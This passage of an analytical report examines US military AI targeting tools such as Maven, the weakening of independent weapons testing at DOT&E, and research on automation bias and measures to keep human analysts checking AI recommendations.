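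Hegseth's order also ended support from contractors at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. For about two months, the remaining staff had no access to the central collection of this data. They also lost some of their secure rooms for work on classified programmes. This could matter for targeting software, because much of its data is secret.

The letter puts the budget cut at almost 80%. Neither the letter nor GAO's summary of its findings lists money for testing AI separately, so it is unclear how much of the cut came from AI testing. The budget request for 2027 included a cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though this may partly be the same cut.

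### Can the services test themselves?

Hegseth's order estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The argument for them is that several organisations were doing similar work. A contractor tests its product, the service tests it again during development, and operational testers then start a third round. In DOT&E's annual report, Quade proposes combining these stages and using data from all of them. He also wants testers to join a programme early, when faults are cheaper to fix. Jeffrey Ding's argument about late feedback supports involving testers early.

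The services also have their own operational testers, and their duties under Directive 3000.09 remain when a programme leaves DOT&E's list, so a shorter list doesn't mean testing of the dropped programmes has stopped. A service's testers may know its equipment better than a small central office does.

Those programmes lose an outside evaluator. The 1988 audit found faults in the services' own reports on all six weapons it covered, and the services still have an incentive to present a favoured weapon well. The members of Congress also asked Hegseth how his plans for DOT&E took account of cuts to the services' own test capabilities. If both are shrinking, neither can easily make up for cuts to the other.

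The "middle tier of acquisition" is a purchasing route for rapid prototypes and quick fielding. By February 2026, only 15 of about 110 programmes using it were on DOT&E's list, and DOT&E staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. GAO reported that concern but did not describe any case in its summary of a service doing so.

GAO's evidence on the effects of the cuts comes largely from people who remained in the office and have a professional interest in its size. But they are also best placed to notice when nobody has time to make an assessment. The Pentagon has offered little evidence in support of the cuts. According to the August letter, as of May 2026 it had given no analysis to justify the reorganisation. GAO reported that DOT&E was analysing its workforce and workload in June, a year after the cuts.

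### Public tests of Maven

DOT&E's latest annual report, published in March 2026, covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Its lists of Pentagon-wide and Army programmes have no entry for Maven. An entry would most likely appear in one of those lists, because Maven served the whole military and the Army had done much to develop it.

Maven is probably absent from these lists because it did not become a programme of record until 2026. Being software rather than a weapon doesn't explain its absence, since the lists include a health-records system, the Army's personnel and pay system, and an older command system, the Global Command and Control System.

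A missing entry also doesn't prove that nobody tested Maven with its users. The results could be classified or held by the Army. Some testing took place during the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises. But no published operational test appears to show how often Maven's users accept its errors or reject its correct output.

The next annual report could be the first to cover Maven as a permanent programme, but the public may not see it. According to a complaint in the August letter, the Pentagon had removed all the unclassified annual reports from DOT&E's website by 31 July 2026. Officers and analysts may also have learned about faults in the systems they use from those reports, so the removal could make it harder for them to judge how far to trust those systems.

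### Thirty days from release to fielding

The strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026 sets the 30-day target for fielding newly released AI models and treats slowness as a danger in itself. It lists testing and evaluation among the barriers to rapid fielding and sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

In principle, the board might use this power to set aside parts of Directive 3000.09 or the 2024 manual, because both are Pentagon policy, although there is no public sign that it has done so. It cannot waive DOT&E's basic duties, which Congress wrote into law.

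The argument for approving military AI quickly is that delay also leads to deaths. Soldiers may die because a tool that would have found the enemy's launchers has not yet been approved. Civilians may die because the old software missed a school that the new software would have recognised. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a fact sheet on the June 2026 order, similarly argues that AI can protect troops and allow precise operations that harm fewer civilians.

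Whether a test is worth the wait depends on how likely it is to find a serious fault, and on how soon users would notice that fault without the test. Suppose a unit receives 1,000 recommendations a month, and its current program gets 30 of them wrong. A new version would get 20 wrong, or 100 if it has a hidden fault. Testers need three months to check for the fault, and always find it if it exists. The table gives the number of wrong recommendations over six months, assuming that users never notice the fault.

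| | New version is sound | New version has the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Field it at once | 120 | 600 |
| Test it for three months first | 150 | 180 |

If p is the chance of a hidden fault, the two policies produce the same number of errors on average when

120(1 − p) + 600p = 150(1 − p) + 180p

which gives p = 1/15, or about 7%. If the chance is higher than that, testing first is better, and if it is lower, the delay does more harm than good. A one-month test that found the same fault would be worth the wait at any chance above about 2%, so making tests faster can be a better answer to delay than leaving them out.

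If users notice the fault after one month and go back to the old program, fielding a faulty version at once leads to 250 wrong recommendations instead of 600, and the break-even chance rises to 30%. Fast fielding is therefore much safer with users who check the output than with complacent users, who may take months to notice that a new version is worse and so strengthen the case for testing first. These figures are invented, and they count recommendations rather than deaths, but both supporters and critics of fast fielding need to know how well users catch errors.

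Critics reply that when the military skips tests, it discovers faults in combat instead of on the test range. The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth argue that the cuts to DOT&E put service members' lives at risk. They also acknowledge problems with the old procedures, citing a December 2025 report in which GAO found that Pentagon policies often failed to involve testers early or to use fast, repeated tests. According to their letter, the Pentagon had acted on none of the report's 13 recommendations by August 2026. Those reforms could have shortened the wait without giving up the tests.

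### The presidential order and Congress

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, replaced a Biden administration memorandum. It directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced models widely available without delay. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift in priority from governance to speed.

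The order still calls for "rigorous" testing. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI and to develop a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations as well as its capabilities. It also provides for an AI test range if Congress funds it. Officials may keep the test methods classified, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published any by early December.

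Most of the terms the order defines describe machines. Reliability means that a system performs as required under given conditions, and robustness means that it keeps performing when conditions change. Controllability, the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, comes closest to describing the user's role. But an analyst who is fully able to correct a program can still accept its mistaken flags. Unless the test methods also measure what users do, a program could meet all of these standards while its users catch almost none of its errors.

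*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, criticizes the memorandum for giving only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. This criticism concerns civil liberties more than the accuracy of targeting.

Congress has considered firmer rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the weapon-review process of Directive 3000.09 into law. A board that can waive only non-statutory requirements could then not waive the process. The draft also defines "appropriate levels of human judgment" more fully. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. DOT&E would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although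 the Arms Control Association notes the proposed cut to DOT&E's budget.

The draft's most useful provision for studying overreliance may be a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If an analyst notices just before a strike that the software has flagged a target wrongly, the event currently may not be recorded outside the unit. These records would help testers choose realistic errors to plant in tests. They would still omit errors that nobody noticed, so a fall in near misses could mean either better software or less careful users.

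In its draft, which was not law, the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has sections on DOT&E's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports and a repository for test data. All three address problems that GAO or the members of Congress had raised. This text was also still a bill. A repository would not by itself replace the staff who used to analyse the data.

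### Less scrutiny and overreliance

There is strong evidence that outside scrutiny of US weapons testing has shrunk, and even supporters of the cuts defend them mainly by arguing that much of the work was unnecessary.

But neither the staff figures nor the audit measures how soldiers and analysts treat AI. Less testing could lead to more overreliance if analysts assume that any program they use has passed thorough tests. Analysts who know that nobody has tested a program properly might instead check it more, or reject its correct warnings. The West Point cadets' responses to the "tested" label suggest that either is possible.

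The strike on the school in Minab came nine months after the cuts to DOT&E, but the timing is weak evidence that the cuts contributed to it. Officials reportedly listed overreliance on AI and staff cuts among the causes of the strike, but those staff cuts were to civilian-harm teams, not to DOT&E. DOT&E might not have tested Maven even with its full staff, and there is no public evidence that it had ever examined whether analysts treated the lack of a flag as approval.

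A comparison over time would be better evidence. If ordinary analysts had caught 70% of planted errors in 2024 but only 40% of equally difficult ones in 2026, overreliance would probably have risen. The Pentagon does not appear to have published such a result for either year.

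## Measures to keep people checking

An analyst can complete the required training, use a thoroughly tested program and still not open the drone video. To make this less likely, an armed force can change its courses, displays, reviews or the time it allows for each target. Kahn and colleagues call automation bias a tractable problem. Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Some training does reduce errors considerably, but apparently only the kinds of errors trainees have encountered.

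### Meeting the machine's mistakes in training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's life-support system in a simulation. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could call up readings to check it. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it, but only half saw it fail during training, when it missed two of ten faults.

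In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly, then gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. The groups were small enough that one person changes these figures by about ten percentage points, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, and training made no difference to this commission error. Students who had seen the aid miss faults had learned to watch the system when the aid reported nothing, but not to doubt its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, trainees saw the aid give wrong diagnoses rather than miss faults. They then checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more when the aid reported nothing.

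For targeting, this suggests that a course full of examples of buildings wrongly flagged as rocket stores would teach analysts to question flags, but they might still trust a map that fails to mark a clinic. They would need to practise on both kinds of error. Trainers would also have to update the examples as the software changed, and analysts might learn to recognise the examples without checking other cases more carefully. Adding past incidents to the Patriot courses did not stop crews from making similar errors in tests.

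Even thorough checking does not always prevent errors. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had called up every reading that showed it was wrong. Instructors could ask trainees to state what the evidence shows before they decide. This would reveal inattention but might not correct misplaced trust.

### Warnings and explanations

A general warning takes little effort to issue, which may be why organisations like it. But an analyst who is told that "the system can make mistakes" still does not know which flag to doubt, and each correct flag makes the warning seem less relevant. Telling the students in the flight simulator to verify had no effect, though explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors.

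People can ignore repeated alerts. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to install software that made the alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering feature if a driver repeatedly failed to pay attention. Regulators opened another investigation in April 2024. Suspending access is stronger than a warning because the user cannot dismiss it, but a military that locks an analyst out would have to decide who does the work instead.

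Whether an explanation helps depends on how easily people can check it. The paper *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people were more likely to become complacent about a reliable aid if it gave no explanation. If a program states that a building "matches 14 features of known rocket stores", an analyst cannot easily test the claim but may find the number impressive. If the program instead points to a launch rail beside the north door in yesterday's image, the analyst can look for it. An explanation that takes an hour to verify may increase reliance because it seems to show that the work has already been done.

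### Judging before the machine does

Analysts could examine a building and record what they think it is before the program shows its answer. This would keep the answer from influencing how they first read the evidence, and would leave a record of each time they changed their minds.

But people who have committed to an answer can still give it up too easily. Holbrook's participants and the West Point cadets all answered before they saw the advice, and Holbrook's participants still gave in to random advice most of the time. Neither experiment compared answering first with seeing the advice first, so the results cannot show how much difference answering first made.

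The method suits identification better than search. If a program picks 50 buildings from 100,000, analysts can't judge all 100,000 beforehand, and if they see only the 50, they know the program flagged every one. A unit could hide this by mixing in 50 unflagged buildings, but that would double the work. Hurried analysts might also record "possible military use" for everything, so the form would have to ask for a specific use and the evidence for it.

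### What the screen shows

Displaying the source and date of each claim would help analysts see when the program's claims have less support than they appear to. A reviewer who saw "naval building, record from 2013, newest image 2019" would have a reason to look for a newer image. Such a label requires developers to preserve the dates as data passes from one program to another.

Commanders reportedly bypassed general warnings about old data before the Minab strike. The software could instead show its strongest alert only for places that have changed since the last review, or block a target from moving forward until someone has opened a recent image. The block would be harder to bypass, but would cause delays when no recent image existed.

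Uncertainty is harder to display than age because the program may be confidently wrong. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a medical paper, warns that a usually reliable system may confidently predict that an unfamiliar kind of case is harmless, and that a busy clinician may not question the result. A targeting program could likewise give a decoy a score of 95%. Analysts therefore also need to know whether the program's tests included places and objects like the ones they are examining.

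Developers can also make users act on individual pieces of evidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a targeting tool whose users confirm or reject additional data before the tool includes it in checks for harm to civilians. This step would not keep users checking if they clicked "confirm" without looking at the data.

A more drastic change is to show what the machine has found but not recommend what to do. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment in which pilots dealt with ice on simulated aircraft. Wrong information impaired their decisions more when the aid also recommended a response than when it only identified the type of icing. Similarly, in an experiment on command-and-control decisions, wrong advice impaired decisions most when it was most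 specific.

Evidence is mixed on whether removing recommendations keeps people checking. In an experiment with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues found complacency and automation bias whether the aid only diagnosed faults, also recommended actions, or carried out the repair once the student agreed. Removing recommendations also loses their benefit when they are right, since the students performed better with automation, by an amount that depended on how much the aid did.

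### A reviewer with different evidence

A second reviewer who reads the same folder adds little, as the pairs of students in the flight simulator showed. *Check the box!*, a paper on automation bias in recruitment, cites a similar result for crews.

A second reviewer would be more useful if their job were to show that the target is wrong and they had information the first reviewer did not use. In an invented example, a program makes 20 errors and the first reviewer catches ten. An independent second reviewer who catches half of the remaining ten leaves five. A second reviewer who sees the same evidence and the first reviewer's approval might catch only one, leaving nine.

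In July 2026 two Democrats and a Republican in the US House introduced a legal version of this check, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. For five years, it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source, except in missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) instead describes a secondary source "not generated exclusively by AI".

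Under either wording, the rule might not have saved the school in Minab, because a commander could have checked the AI's recommendation against the old database record and found that they agreed. The rule could prevent this only if the second source had to be recent and independent of the first. The AI re-checks adopted after Minab would have to meet the same conditions.

Using a reviewer mainly takes extra labour. The review may become a formality, or the reviewer may object to everything until the commander stops listening. A unit could watch for both problems by counting how many objections turn out to be correct.

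### Planted errors and time to check

In the life-support experiment, the aid missed a second fault later in the test. This time only 22% of the students who had received only a warning beforehand overlooked it, close to the 18% of those who had seen failures in training. The warned students had apparently learned as much from one failure during use as the others had from training.

The reliance drills described earlier could create such experiences safely if analysts learned afterwards which planted errors they had missed. For an analyst who handles 50 flags a day and encounters a real error once every four days, one planted error a day would make errors five times as common and add about 2% to the work.

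Someone might strike a planted target. Analysts may also learn what planted errors look like and check everything else less carefully. Twenty planted errors are too few to judge one person. Someone who catches 14 has a measured rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 50% to almost 90%. Pooling results across a unit would be more informative and less likely to make individuals reject every doubtful flag to protect their score.

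Planted errors will not help if analysts have no time to check the system's recommendations. A limit on approvals per hour would guarantee them some time. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift. This supports breaks and lighter workloads, but neither that paper nor the pathology experiment shows which limit on approvals would work.

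In a June 2026 letter to Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups asked that operators have enough time and information for genuine judgement. The staff time needed would depend on the number of targets. Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, quotes a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that US forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. If two people had each spent half an hour checking every target, the checks would have needed about 63 people working eight-hour shifts for those four days. They could have done some of the checking earlier, because planners had chosen many of the targets before the war.

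A limit on approvals would give analysts time to check but would not ensure that they used it. An analyst allowed two approvals an hour could make each in 20 seconds and spend the rest of the time on other work. Commanders could also turn the limit into a quota, or have software discard more candidate targets before a person sees them, which would move the unchecked decision to an earlier stage. In air defence, where a missile may arrive within a minute, an hourly limit could fatally delay a response.

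### Evidence from soldiers and from other fields

Most of the evidence for these measures comes from students, aviation and medicine.

| Measure | Closest evidence | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Real machine errors in training | Life-support simulation | Engineering students |
| Human judgement first | Aircraft and drone experiments, with no comparison of the order | Cadets and members of the public |
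| More informative displays | Icing simulation, and strike scenarios with more detailed intelligence | Pilots, and Israeli military personnel |
| Second reviewer | Flight simulation in pairs | Students |
| Planted errors | Second missed fault in the life-support simulation | Engineering students |
| Limits on approvals | Pathology experiment with and without a time limit | Pathology experts |

The Israeli experiment comes closest to testing one of the measures on serving personnel, but it measured how many strikes they approved, not whether more detail helped them catch errors. The changes to Patriot training also involved soldiers, but there was no comparison group. Armed forces may have run better tests without publishing them. If they haven't, a unit that adopts one of these measures should treat the first months as a trial.

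### When doubt goes too far

A measure that makes people doubt a machine may also make them reject it when it is right. Manzey and colleagues found that a machine's failures affect people more strongly than its record of correct results. An analyst who has just missed three planted errors may start to dismiss correct flags, and a reviewer whose job is to find objections can nearly always find one, even when the machine is right.

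The following invented figures compare two measures in a unit that receives 1,000 flags, 20 of them wrong.

| | False flags approved | Correct flags rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before any measure | 8 of 20 | 49 of 980 |
| After a measure that spreads doubt | 4 of 20 | 245 of 980 |
| After a measure that improves checking | 4 of 20 | 49 of 980 |

The measure that spreads doubt has made analysts reject a quarter of the correct flags. A commander who counted only false flags would miss this and think the measures equally good.

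The unit should count rejected warnings about schools and other protected sites separately, because wrongly rejecting one can kill civilians. Planted tests should therefore include correct warnings of this kind as well as false targets. Where analysts judge before seeing the machine's answer, the unit can also compare how often they then correct a wrong judgement with how often they abandon a right one. More delays could also be a sign of aversion, since people who distrust a program may ask for repeated reviews without formally rejecting anything.

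More human control is not always safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of the US Navy telling F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight computer's task is narrow and thoroughly understood, unlike that of a program deciding what a building is for. But the example shows that a military should justify each measure by its effect on errors, not by how much it involves a person.

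### International texts

States have begun to recognise automation bias in writing. The United States issued its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023, according to *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Kahn notes that both the declaration and the "rolling text" of the UN group of experts negotiating on autonomous weapons refer to this bias.

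Neither text requires armed forces to adopt the measures described above. A political declaration expresses states' intentions and, unlike a treaty, creates no legal duty. The UN text was still a draft on 1 September 2026, when Human Rights Watch welcomed its combination of prohibitions and regulations in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Kahn wrote in November 2025, so later drafts may treat automation bias differently. Because the negotiations concern autonomous weapons, even a finished treaty might not cover software that only recommends targets to a person.

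### The hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US Congress, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The five listed witnesses came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*).

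Researchers had made similar arguments before. Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that adding a person at the end of the process can create only the appearance of control, and that it draws attention away from earlier stages such as preparing the data. The Minab strike supports this point, because the error was already in the data when reviewers received it. Just Security adds that oversight may become a "procedural formality" if operators lose the expertise and confidence to challenge a system.

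Defenders of current practice had made their case earlier in the year. In written testimony to the House in May, Stanley (2026) said that the Maven team had built tools that "amplify human judgment". Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol in June that his staff had often left information unexamined because they had too few analysts. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, distinguished AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* stresses that analysts verify intelligence, lawyers review targets and commanders decide.

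Votel's point is a strong argument for using AI, because analysts can miss a school in an image they never open, but it is a weaker argument for approving AI's recommendations quickly. Listing the people who take part in each decision does not address the witnesses' objection either, because they doubted whether human approval was effective, not whether it took place. The critics' evidence is also incomplete, because examples of failed oversight do not show how often oversight succeeds.

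Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. A moratorium would prevent people from relying on AI too much, but it would also prevent AI from finding errors that people miss. Whether civilians would be safer depends partly on how well analysts work without AI. The record that listed the Minab school as a military building, for example, came from the older, largely manual system.
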